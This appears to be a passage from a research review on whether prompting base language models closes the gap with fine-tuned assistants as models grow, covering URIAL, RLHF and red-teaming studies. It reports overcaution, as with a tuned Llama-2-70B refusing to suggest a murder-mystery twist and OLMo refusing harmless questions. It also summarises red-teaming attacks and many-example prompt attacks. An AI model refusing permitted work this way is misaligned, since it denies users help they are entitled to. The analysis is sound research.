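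Another part of the same study shows a faint sign of the gap narrowing. The contractors also judged answers to requests that customers had written for plain GPT-3. The customers had phrased these requests to draw a good continuation out of a base model, so the requests already acted as prompts and the researchers left out the extra one. The results were much the same as before, except that the RLHF models trained with the full recipe did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

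Win rates are also awkward for comparing gaps because they bunch together near 0% and 100%. Two small models that both lose almost every comparison will seem close even if one is much better. Elo scores avoid this problem but assume that preferences follow the Elo formula. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT's 85% win rate over bare GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 301 Elo points, and its 71% win rate over prompted GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 156. The prompt therefore closes 48% of the gap in Elo points, compared with 40% in win rates. Since the choice of unit can change this share by eight percentage points at a single size, a modest trend across sizes could easily depend on it.

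On programming, RLHF may have had no advantage over prompting. Bai and colleagues applied it to models that had been trained further on Python, using feedback that contained hardly any code. RLHF lowered the small models' scores on HumanEval and raised the large models' scores, and the largest model's improvement remained after a search over ten decoding settings. But the improvement was modest, and a base code model prompted with a couple of code examples did slightly better.

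### Resistance to attack

The clearest case of a widening gap comes from red teaming, in which people try to make a model behave badly. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts on Anthropic's models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and continued with the more harmful one.

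The workers did not know which of four kinds of assistant they were facing. The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt to make it answer in dialogue. The prompted model had the fourteen conversations of the HHH prompt. The third kind used rejection sampling, in which the prompted model wrote sixteen answers, a reward model ranked them, and the worker saw only the two it ranked least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF, using the same kind of reward model.

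The team used the reward model to score every answer for harmlessness and compared the assistants by the worst score in each conversation. The RLHF models became significantly harder to attack as they grew. The other three kinds, including the prompted models, showed no trend, so the gap between RLHF and prompting widens with size. The HHH prompt did not protect significantly better than the single sample conversation, and at 52 billion parameters the prompted model even appeared slightly more harmful than the plain one.

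The flat curve surprised the researchers, because the HHH prompt had been especially effective on large models in the earlier toxicity tests. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentence openings in those tests are less adversarial than a person who adapts to the model's replies. Their suggestion can be extended, because a prompted assistant infers its role from the text in front of it, and an attacker writes part of that text. A larger model may be better at picking up both the character of the helpful assistant and whatever the attacker suggests, so the two improvements could cancel out. RLHF trains the behavior into the weights, where the conversation can't weaken it so easily. The reward model had also trained on this kind of attack, while the prompt's fourteen conversations contain no examples of it. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the results for the plain and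 prompted models.

The effect may be smaller than it appears, because RLHF trained the models to raise the same score that the team then used to judge them. Each assistant also learned from a reward model of its own size, up to 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models were more robust, and that assistants trained against small ones eventually scored badly when judged by the largest. Part of the trend may therefore come from better reward models rather than from larger assistants being better at learning. The workers' own ratings of how successful their attacks were showed no clear trend with size for any kind of assistant. Those ratings are also noisy, since three reviewers who read a sample of the conversations often disagreed with the workers and with one another about whether an attack had succeeded.

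Rejection sampling made models the hardest to attack at every size, and RLHF matched it on the harmlessness score only at 52 billion parameters. Rejection sampling does not change the prompted model's weights, so even the smallest prompted model must have been producing some answers that the reward model scored as harmless, often because they were evasive. RLHF turned such occasional answers into normal behaviour more reliably as models grew.

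Later evidence on attacks does not show a general advantage for larger models. Canale reviews one study that found no relation between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and another that found that attacks which fill the prompt with examples needed fewer examples to succeed on larger models. These studies measure how safe the assistants are at each size, not how much safer they are than a prompted version of the same base model.

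### Pretraining at one size, fine-tuning at another

In all these experiments, the base model and the fine-tuned model grow together. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, found a way to vary them separately. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, combines a base model of size N with the change that fine-tuning made to a model of size M. For a question x and an answer y,

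π(y|x) ∝ base_N(y|x) × tuned_M(y|x) / base_M(y|x).

The ratio measures how much more or less likely fine-tuning made each answer at size M. Multiplying by it applies the same adjustment to the other base model. In practice, the method works token by token, rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one.

The formula comes from the theory of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The optimal solution multiplies the base model's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the result. Conversely, any tuned model is the optimal solution for some reward, namely β times the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned probability to the base probability. The ratio can therefore represent what fine-tuning taught, whether or not the developers used reinforcement learning.

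Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The probabilities below are invented but follow their example.

| Answer | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His year of birth | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 60% | 11% |
| The right city | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 35% | 76% |
| A wrong city | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 5% | 13% |

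The small tuned model answers the question with a place, but it hasn't learned which place is correct. The large base model has learned the city but tends to answer with the year. Combining them produces the correct city.

The researchers tried this on three model families, Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large base models had between 65 and 180 billion. GPT-4 judged the answers to 256 everyday requests and 256 questions people had asked online about science, history and similar subjects. It estimated how factual each answer was and, as a measure of helpfulness, how likely it was to satisfy a critical user. The researchers then rescaled the results so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1.

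Increasing only the size of the base model mostly improved factuality, while increasing only the size at which fine-tuning took place mostly improved helpfulness. A large base model with a small model's fine-tuning achieved nearly 70% of the large tuned model's advantage in factuality.

The adjustment learned at 7 billion parameters improved helpfulness noticeably less than the one learned at 70 billion, so fine-tuning a larger model seems to teach it more than a style that any model could learn. However, the small model's adjustment may also fit a large model badly for reasons unrelated to its content, for instance by suppressing mistakes that only the small model makes. If larger models do learn more from fine-tuning, the gap between prompted and fine-tuned assistants should narrow more readily on factual questions than on helpfulness, because a prompted assistant has its base model's knowledge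 but misses what fine-tuning teaches. The experiment did not test this directly, as it included no prompted assistant.

### Recent training at several sizes

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 that apply the same training recipe at several model sizes use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. None of the three described here compares training to using an assistant prompt, so they show only how the gain from training changes with model size, and their results differ on whether it grows or shrinks.

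*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach five Qwen2.5 models to call external tools. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters improved only a little, while the larger ones, up to 14 billion, improved substantially. All five were already instruction-tuned, so the results concern additional post-training.

*ReToolSQL* (2026) found a larger gain for the smaller of two models trained to turn questions into database queries with the same rewards and tools. Google's Gemma 4 E4B Instruct rose from 65.12% to 68.45% correct, a gain of 3.33 points, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model rose from 71.71% to 73.66%, a gain of 1.95. The researchers think the larger model's better starting point left less room to improve. But having fewer errors to fix cannot fully explain the difference, because training also removed a smaller share of the larger model's errors,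 6.9% compared with about 9.5% for the smaller model.

The models' repeated attempts suggest another reason. In sixteen attempts at a question, the smaller model wrote 6.31 different queries on average and the larger one 3.37. The chance that at least one of the sixteen was right exceeded the accuracy of a single attempt by 16.15 points for the smaller model and 6.28 for the larger. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces, so it works best where a model is sometimes right and often wrong. A very weak model rarely produces a correct answer to reward, and a strong one has few failures left that another attempt would fix. This could reconcile the two studies, since the smallest Qwen models may have been too weak to learn much from the training and the larger Gemma model may have been past the point of greatest benefit. However, the studies also used different tasks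 and model families.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers a more controlled test. The researchers pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same mixture of 50 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems directly to these base models. The larger model was better before reinforcement learning but did not gain more from it. Another 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained from scratch with 10 billion additional tokens rich in mathematics, gained substantially more than either. Over this narrow range of sizes, the content of the pretraining data affected the gains from reinforcement learning more than the number of parameters did.

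## Do a few examples in the prompt close more of the gap for larger models?

In December 2023, Lin and colleagues tested the URIAL prompt on two sizes of Meta's Llama-2 and compared each prompted model with a tuned version of the same base model. By their scores, the prompt closed 91% of the gap at 7 billion parameters and slightly more than all of it at 70 billion. The prompt added almost the same number of points at both sizes, but tuning added less to the larger model, so there was a smaller gap to close.

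### How URIAL works

URIAL stands for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". The prompt opens with a short system text adapted from the system prompt for Llama-2's chat model. This text introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant and describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest. Under these instructions, the assistant should give well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone and may refuse some controversial requests.

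The prompt then gives three questions with answers. In the first, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathizes and suggests talking to someone or going to the authorities. In the second, a detective asks how to get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights. The third asks for common types of renewable energy. The answers to the last two begin with a greeting and a restatement of the question, continue with a numbered list, and end with a summary and an offer of more help. The team chose this layout because ChatGPT and similar assistants often use it.

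The real user's question comes fourth, and the base model continues the text with an answer. It uses greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token, with a mild penalty for repetition. The whole prefix is 1,011 tokens (671 words), about a seventh of the length of the HHH prompt.

On Llama-2-7B, URIAL scored 4.33 on a scale of 1 to 5, higher than three simpler prompts. A zero-shot template that only labels the question and the answer scored 2.90, three plain examples scored 3.18, and three examples retrieved for each question from a collection of 800,000 scored 3.72. URIAL's fixed examples, written in the right style, therefore did better than examples chosen to match the question's subject. But URIAL also includes system text and an example of a refusal, and about half of its lead over retrieval disappears when the safety score is excluded.

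### Llama-2 at two sizes

The test, called just-eval-instruct, has 1,000 requests drawn from existing collections. Of these, 800 are ordinary requests for things such as information, advice, writing, reasoning and code. GPT-4 grades the answers on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The other 200 are meant to draw out harmful answers, and ChatGPT grades the responses for safety alone. The overall score is the mean of the scores on these six aspects.

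| Base model | Zero-shot | URIAL | Tuned | Gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 0.14 | 91% |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 | −0.07 | 105% |

The tuned models are Meta's own chat versions, which were trained with RLHF. To save memory, the team ran the 70-billion-parameter models compressed to four bits per weight. At 7 billion parameters, the share of the gap closed is (4.33 − 2.90) / (4.47 − 2.90) = 1.43 / 1.57, or about 91%. At 70 billion it is 1.41 / 1.34, or about 105%, because the prompted model outscored the tuned one.

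The change in these fractions comes mostly from training, whose gain falls from 1.57 points to 1.34 in the larger model. The prompt's gain hardly moves, from 1.43 points to 1.41. The larger model starts 0.43 points higher, so the prompt adds nearly the same amount to a higher baseline.

Both shares depend on measuring the bare model's score with the zero-shot template, which is already a small prompt because it marks where an answer should begin. A base model given only the question would probably score lower, which would push the 7-billion-parameter share closer to 100% and make the two sizes look more alike.

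Llama-2-70B also needs little prompting. With only the system text and the renewable-energy example, 543 tokens in all, it scored 4.62, which closes 96% of the gap. This fits the 2021 finding that Anthropic's two largest models did nearly as well with one sample conversation as with fourteen. But Lin and colleagues give no one-example score for Llama-2-7B, so we can't tell whether the smaller model needs more examples.

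### The part played by safety

Separating safety from the other five aspects changes the picture. The gaps below come from unrounded means.

| Base model and aspects | Zero-shot | URIAL | Tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, safety | 1.57 | 4.29 | 5.00 | 0.71 |
| 7B, other five | 3.16 | 4.34 | 4.36 | 0.02 |
| 70B, safety | 1.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 | 0.04 |
| 70B, other five | 3.70 | 4.69 | 4.60 | −0.10 |

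At 7 billion parameters, safety accounts for nearly the whole gap. The prompted model already matched the tuned one on the other five aspects, so a larger model had no gap to close there. Safety also accounts for a little over half of how much the overall gap changes between the two model sizes.

On safety, the prompt does work better on the larger model. The two models' zero-shot scores are about equally bad, but the prompt adds 3.46 points to the larger model's score and 2.72 to the smaller one's. With only the renewable-energy example, which shows no refusal, the larger model scored 4.88 for safety, higher than the 4.29 the smaller model scored with all three examples, one of which is a refusal. The larger model seems to follow the system text's general description of a safe assistant. Similarly, Anthropic's large models became more harmless with a prompt that contained no refusals.

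A longer prompt can partly make up for this difference in size. When the prompt grew from three examples to eight, with one added each for mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety, Llama-2-7B's safety score rose to 4.97, almost the tuned model's 5.00. Its mean on the other five aspects fell from 4.34 to 4.25, so the overall gap shrank only from 0.14 to 0.10.

The safety result can hold even though Anthropic's red-teaming study found that prompted models became no harder to attack as they grew. The requests in just-eval-instruct are fixed, so they don't test the models against attackers who adapt.

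### Strong base models and large ones

Lin and colleagues write that URIAL beats SFT and RLHF when the base model is strong. They say "strong" rather than "large" because their third base model, Mistral-7B, is the same size as Llama-2-7B. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, while Mistral's own SFT model scored 4.44. The prompted model was ahead on all six aspects, and the gap of −0.19 is further below zero than the one for Llama-2-70B. Size alone does not explain this result, because Mistral-7B would then have behaved like Llama-2-7B.

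The team argues that Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B share better pretraining. They cite published benchmark results for both models and the larger Llama's higher zero-shot scores. They conclude that when a base model is well pretrained, SFT and RLHF may matter less than people had believed, "at least in the scenarios covered by our evaluation".

The Mistral result supports this less firmly than it seems, because a negative gap can come from a low tuned score as easily as from a high prompted one. Mistral's tuned model scored slightly below Llama-2-7B's chat version, 4.44 against 4.47, even though the team considers Mistral the better base model. Fine-tuning may even have done some damage. When the team asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the prompted base model correctly answered that it had become Meta, while the tuned model answered that it had not changed. In the MT-Bench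 scores given earlier, though, the tuned model is slightly ahead of the prompted one.

The Llama models present a similar problem. Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, saying that such stories could cause harm, and GPT-4 scored the answer 1 for helpfulness. The prompted base model offered ten ideas and scored 5. Such excessive caution lowers tuned(N), but it comes from one company's recipe and is weak evidence of what training could achieve at that size. Training may not be the only cause, since the team ran the chat models with their recommended system prompts, which it acknowledges can push a model towards safety.

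The measured gap depends partly on which tuned model is used for comparison. Vicuna-7B, an SFT model built on Llama-2-7B, scored 4.46 overall, almost the same as Meta's chat version, but it was less safe and more helpful. On the five aspects other than safety, it was 0.09 points ahead of URIAL, while Meta's model was 0.02 ahead. At 70 billion parameters, the team tested only one tuned model. An equally safe model that was less prone to refuse could have erased the prompt's lead of 0.07.

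The comparison also covers only two sizes of one model family, so it cannot show whether a difference between them is a trend or a peculiarity of either model. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 would have added a third point, but the test did not include it.

### Near the top of the scale

The relevant scores all lie between 4.3 and 4.8 on a scale that ends at 5. A test has a *ceiling effect* when good answers score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate a good model from a better one. On just-eval-instruct, Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 4.74, ChatGPT 4.75 and the two versions of GPT-4 4.79 and 4.80. Since GPT-4 scored at most 0.06 points higher than the prompted Llama-2, the test doesn't measure much of what separates them. Some of the difference appears in the paper's breakdown by task, where the open models were weaker than OpenAI's at coding, mathematics and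 science.

A ceiling probably explains part of the fall in training's gain, because the larger model starts higher and has less room to improve. But it cannot explain why the gap turned negative, since compressing the top of a scale brings two scores together without changing their order. The prompted model's shortfall from a perfect 5 was about 26% larger than the tuned model's at 7 billion parameters and about 21% smaller at 70 billion. Something else must have reversed the order, such as the comparator, the graders or a real advantage of the prompt.

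The graders may well favour URIAL's style. Its system text calls for well-structured, detailed and engaging answers, and GPT-4's instructions for grading clarity, depth and engagement use much the same words. The examples imitate the layout of ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's models then grade the results. Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored 4.65 for engagement, higher than either version of GPT-4. That is believable as a judgment of tone, but engagement makes up one sixth of the total score. Such graders often favour longer answers, but that doesn't explain URIAL's lead at 70 billion parameters, where its answers averaged 171 words and the tuned model's averaged 258.

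The team checked the grading against people. Annotators accepted 94.1% of the explanations that GPT-4 gave for its scores, and human preferences between pairs of answers agreed with the models' judgments 87.8% of the time. On a sample of 100 requests, people compared URIAL directly with the tuned models:

| Base model | URIAL better | Tuned better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.0% | 8.9% | 71.1% |
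| Llama-2-70B | 16.5% | 8.4% | 75.1% |

In most cases people saw no difference, but when they had a preference, they chose the prompted model about twice as often. This is good evidence that the prompted models were about as good on these requests. The comparison did not include Llama-2-7B, so it doesn't show whether the gap changes with model size.

The comparison was also uneven, because the base models had three carefully written examples and the tuned models had none. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (2024) tested the URIAL prompt on a model that was already tuned, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's average on just-eval-instruct rose from 4.07 with a basic prompt to 4.26 with URIAL, and to 4.40 with an automatically optimized prompt. URIAL's gain of 0.19 is as large as the prompted base model's lead over the tuned one for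 Mistral, and larger than that lead at 70 billion parameters. If the tuned models in the 2023 test had received the same prompt, they might have stayed ahead. Giving both models the prompt would measure a different gap from the one defined at the start, but it would show whether training still adds something once the prompt is there.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Lin and colleagues write that coding, mathematics and interactive agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) may still require tuning, and they do not recommend replacing SFT and RLHF everywhere.

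Later results on one of the same base models support this. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) gave the three-example URIAL prompt to base models from three families and tested them on eleven benchmarks with known answers, covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge. The scores are average percentages correct, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

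| Base model | Bare | URIAL | Tuned | Gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 33.8 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 9.1 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12.4 | 59.8 | 74.4 | 14.6 | 76% |
| OLMo-7B | 28.9 | 16.2 | 39.2 | 23.0 | −123% |

For Llama-2-70B, the same prompt that closed 105% of the gap on open-ended requests closed only 60% on tasks with right answers. Graders' stylistic preferences cannot explain the remaining nine points on such tasks. The prompted model therefore appeared to outperform the fine-tuned one only on open-ended requests.

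The share for OLMo-7B is negative because the model did worse with the prompt than without it. It mistook harmless questions for unsafe ones and refused to answer them, and it got nothing right on a coin-flipping puzzle. One of URIAL's three examples is a refusal, and OLMo apparently copied it too readily. The three models in the table come from different developers, so their order can't show an effect of size, even though the smallest model has the largest gap.

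Fei and colleagues also ran URIAL on just-eval-instruct, with GPT-4o as the grader. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.39 over five aspects, whereas GPT-4 had given the compressed version 4.69 in the original test. That difference of 0.30 is about four times the prompt's 0.07 lead over the chat model, so scores from different runs of this test should not be mixed.

### Comparing the models token by token

Lin and colleagues had a second reason for thinking that tuning changes little. They used greedy decoding to generate a tuned model's answer to a question. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, and recorded the rank η that the base model gave the tuned model's next token. A position is *unshifted* if η = 1, *marginal* if η is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if η is greater than 3. The procedure measures *token-distribution shift*, the change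 that tuning makes to the probabilities of the next token.

Lin and colleagues report the following averages over 1,000 requests:

| Base and tuned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B and its instruct version | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The shifted tokens mostly concern style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carry knowledge mostly fall at unshifted positions. For example, when asked for the smallest breed of dog, the tuned model names the Chihuahua, and the base model would have picked the same word at that point. The differences are greatest at the start of an answer and then fade. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes the same pattern between base and instruction-tuned models and attributes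 it to the growing context.

The 77.7% agreement rate needs careful interpretation because the tuned model wrote that context. By the time the base model predicts "Chihuahua", the tuned model has begun a polite and relevant answer, and the base model only has to continue it. If agreement at each position were independent, the base model's greedy choices would match the first ten tokens of the tuned model's answer only about 8% of the time. The tuned Llama also had Meta's system prompt, which includes safety instructions, while the base model had the plain template, so some of the shift may come from the prompt rather than from training.

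Changing a small number of tokens can greatly improve a base model's answers. Fei and colleagues let a base model write an answer but had a small tuned model supply the next word wherever the base model was unsure. With help from the 7-billion-parameter chat model, Llama-2-70B's score on the eleven benchmarks rose from 33.8% to 57.9%, slightly above that of its own tuned version. In most cases only about a tenth of the tokens came from the small model. When asked how many slices of apple three people ate, the base model alone added 1, 1 and 1. When the small model began the answer with an offer to solve the problem step by step, wording that would count as style, the base model worked out the correct total of 6.

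A low share of shifted tokens also doesn't mean that a model has learned little. *ADEPT* (2025) measured this share in a model after further pretraining on medicine, which was meant to add knowledge, and found shifts at only 2.18% of positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared SFT with a form of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. SFT shifted more tokens, many of them related to formatting, while reinforcement learning shifted fewer, mainly those most relevant to mathematical and procedural reasoning.

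The models in all three pairs in the 2023 comparison have 7 billion parameters. The appendix mentions further pairs but shows none that are larger, so we can't use the results to determine whether training shifts fewer tokens in a bigger model. Fei and colleagues analysed Llama-2-70B and its chat version, using the same definition of a shifted position. In the results they plot, more than 80% of the shifted positions are among the 11% of positions where the base model's most likely token has a probability below one half, so at most about 14% of all positions are shifted. The true share could be above or below the 7.8% for the smaller pair, and the two analyses used different questions.

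## Does the gap also shrink with size in other model families?

Lin and colleagues compared two sizes of one model family, Llama-2 (2023). In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested the URIAL prompt on nine base models and found that it usually trails fine-tuning, "especially with more capable base LLMs". Their results on size are mixed. On the first answer in a conversation, the larger model has a smaller gap in both Llama-2 and Llama-3. On the second answer, the gap shrinks with size in Llama-2 but grows in Llama-3. The gap also tends to be wider in newer generations, largely because the tuned versions improved.

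### Nine base models on MT-Bench

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories, such as coding, writing and role-play, and each of the two answers in a conversation gets its own grade. Zhao and colleagues compared each prompted base model with the tuned version from the same developer. Unlike the 2023 version, the URIAL prompt they print has no refusal among its three examples. It keeps the question about renewable energy and adds an arithmetic problem and instructions for deep-frying a turkey.

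Subtracting the prompted scores from the tuned ones gives these gaps, in points on the ten-point scale:

| Base model | First answer | Second answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.39 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.24 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.45 | 2.77 | 2.11 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.25 | 3.42 | 2.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 2.42 | 1.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | −0.18 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
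| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 1.07 | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 3.99 | 2.49 |

Only Llama-2 and Llama-3 appear at two sizes. At the larger size, the average gap almost disappears for Llama-2, as it did on Lin and colleagues' own test, but grows slightly for Llama-3.

Small differences in this table mean little. The test has only 80 questions, and the bare Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers in one of the team's experiments and 6.52 in another. The average gap for Llama-2-70B is no bigger than that 0.09-point difference, and the fall in Llama-3's first-answer gap, from 1.45 to 1.25, is only about twice as big.

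The larger prompted model may also look closer to its tuned version because scores can't go above 10. On first answers, prompted Llama-3-8B fell 3.16 points short of 10 and its tuned version fell 1.71 short, a ratio of 1.8. At 70 billion parameters the shortfalls were 2.29 and 1.04, a ratio of 2.2, so by this measure the larger prompted model was further behind its tuned version than the smaller one was.

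The URIAL code repository from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) has prompted scores for more models. On first answers, Llama-2 scored 5.75 at 7 billion parameters, 6.27 at 13 billion and 7.61 at 70 billion, a little under 0.6 points for each doubling in size. Google's Gemma rose from 5.08 at 2 billion parameters to 6.97 at 7 billion, and the Yi family from 5.96 at 6 billion to 7.19 at 34 billion. Prompted assistants improve with size in all three families, but the repository lists no tuned MT-Bench scores for these models, so it does not show what happens to the gap. Size also predicts little across families. Microsoft's phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 7.04, well above the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2.

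AI2 also compared the two prompted Llama-2 models directly with their chat versions on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 single-turn requests. At 7 billion parameters, the prompted model was more helpful in 42% of cases and less helpful in 37%. At 70 billion, it was more helpful in 35% and less helpful in 22%, so its lead grew from 5 points to 13. On MT-Bench, the chat version is better at the smaller size, but the prompted model again does relatively better at the larger size.

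### Follow-up questions

Lin and colleagues suggested that URIAL can handle longer conversations by adding the earlier exchanges to the prompt as further examples. They took this as a sign that much of a tuned model's conversational ability comes from its base model. The MT-Bench results give less support to this view, because the gap is wider on the second answer than on the first for all nine models.

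Some of the strongest base models did worst. Llama-3-70B scored 5.09 on second answers, compared with 6.61 for the older Llama-2-70B. GPT-4's base model fell from 7.96 on first answers to 5.04 on second ones. On humanities questions, it averaged 5.93 over both answers, compared with 8.08 for prompted Llama-2-7B. GPT-4's base model surely knows more about the humanities than Llama-2-7B, so the prompt must have failed to draw that knowledge out.

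Zhao and colleagues suspected that the examples were the cause, since each one shows a single question and answer. They had GPT-4o write follow-up questions and answers, and tried several prompts with two-turn examples. When they extended URIAL's own three examples in this way, Llama-3.1-8B's score on second answers rose from 5.31 to 6.44. A prompt with the original three examples, three new two-turn examples and labels to separate the two groups raised the score to 6.71, cutting the second-answer gap from 2.42 to 1.02. The same prompt reduced Mistral-7B-v0.2's gap from 1.66 to 0.90.

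They did not try this on a larger model, so the most important result in the table is hard to interpret. The wider second-answer gap in Llama-3-70B may mean that larger models need more post-training to hold a conversation, or only that a single-turn prompt works poorly for them. Better examples would have to raise Llama-3-70B's score by 2.40 points to bring its gap down to the 1.02 points that remained for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 1.40 points that the smaller model gained.

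A poor conversational format is unlikely to be the whole problem. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3-70B, the gap over both answers grew most in coding, from 1.80 to 3.50, and in mathematics, from 2.45 to 3.55. The prompted model's coding score rose only from 4.15 to 4.35, while the tuned model's rose from 5.95 to 7.85. The gap shrank in reasoning, writing and information extraction. Each category has only ten questions, so these figures are imprecise, but coding and mathematics are also where Lin and colleagues expected tuning to remain necessary.

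### Changes in the tuned model

The next table separates changes in the tuned score from changes in the prompted score. Its first two rows compare sizes and its last two compare generations.

| Comparison | Tuned, first answer | Prompted, first answer | Tuned, second answer | Prompted, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B to 70B | +0.23 | +1.86 | +1.12 | +2.70 |
| Llama-3, 8B to 70B | +0.67 | +0.87 | +1.09 | +0.44 |
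| Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B | +1.59 | +0.10 | +1.48 | −1.52 |
| Mistral-7B, v0.1 to v0.2 | +0.75 | −0.50 | +0.82 | −0.31 |

In Llama-2, the first-answer gap closed because a tenfold increase in parameters greatly improved the prompted model but barely improved the tuned one. Llama-2-70B's chat version was probably not close to what post-training could achieve at that size. The tuned Llama-3-8B, which is about a ninth as large, scored 8.29 on first answers, compared with 7.37 for the tuned Llama-2-70B, although Llama-3-8B also had a newer base model. A better tuned Llama-2-70B would have left a wider gap and a weaker trend.

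From Llama-2 to Llama-3, the gap at 70 billion parameters widened by 1.49 points on first answers, almost entirely because the tuned model improved. Meta changed both pretraining and post-training between the two generations, so the scores alone do not show which change was responsible. But better pretraining alone would probably have improved the prompted model too, and its score rose by only 0.10. On second answers, about half of the increase in the gap came from the tuned model's improvement and half from the prompted model's decline.

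The tuned model accounted for 0.79 points of the increase in Mistral's average gap noted earlier, and the prompted model for 0.40. This split matters when interpreting *RIDE* (2025), which builds prompts from examples rewritten in a chosen style and reports that the base model of Mistral-7B-v0.1 outperformed its tuned version on three datasets. URIAL also beat that tuned version on first answers, so the RIDE result reflects an early and rather weak tuned model as much as it reflects the prompting.

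Prompted scores may also fall because the examples in URIAL, which Lin and colleagues developed on models from 2023, suit newer models less well. Zhao and colleagues suggest this explanation and found some support for it when they moved prompts between models. Three extra examples they had selected for Mistral-7B-v0.2 raised Mixtral-8x22B's first-answer score from 8.28 to 8.58 but lowered a long-context Llama-2-7B's from 5.19 to 5.10. If the best examples differ between base models, a fixed prompt will exaggerate the gap for models it was not designed for.

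Giving the tuned model the same prompt does not necessarily help it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained from URIAL on just-eval-instruct, but on MT-Bench the prompt lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's average from 7.55 to 7.21. The Mistral model was therefore not disadvantaged by being compared without the prompt against a prompted base model.

### Decoding, more examples and equal data

Zhao and colleagues looked more closely at Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Decoding settings matter a lot to a bare base model but less to a prompted one. URIAL gave similar results at nearly every setting except the most random one, where the model could pick even very unlikely tokens. The tuned model held up even there, probably because fine-tuning had concentrated its probabilities on good answers. The size of the gap therefore depends on how the tester samples, and URIAL's greedy decoding with a repetition penalty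 favours the base model.

With those settings, the bare models do well enough to change the verdict on the prompt:

| Model and answer | Bare | URIAL | Tuned | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.2, first | 6.52 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 31% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2, second | 5.68 | 5.55 | 7.21 | −8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first | 6.25 | 6.95 | 8.27 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second | 5.17 | 5.31 | 7.73 | 5% |

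On first answers, the prompt delivers about a third of the improvement that training does, and on second answers it delivers almost none. On Lin and colleagues' test, the shares for Llama-2 were 91% and 105%. Without bare MT-Bench scores for the larger models, we can't tell whether the share rises with size on that benchmark, even for Llama-2, where the gap clearly shrinks.

The team drew its prompt examples from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 requests and answers written by GPT-4-Turbo. First-answer scores rose until the prompt held between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off, although Llama-3.1-8B had room for 250. Second-answer scores fell as more single-turn examples were added, eventually below those of the bare model.

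Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding many. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best one, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.81 and cut the gap from 1.32 to 0.46. However, they chose the examples by their scores on MT-Bench itself, and the same prompt helped less on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 7.28% to 8.19%. Still, part of the gap in the first table evidently comes from the choice of prompt.

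The official tuned models were trained on far more data than any prompt can hold. To compare the two methods on equal terms, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned both base models on between 3 and 4,000 examples from SkillMix. They then prompted the untuned versions with as many of the same examples as would fit.

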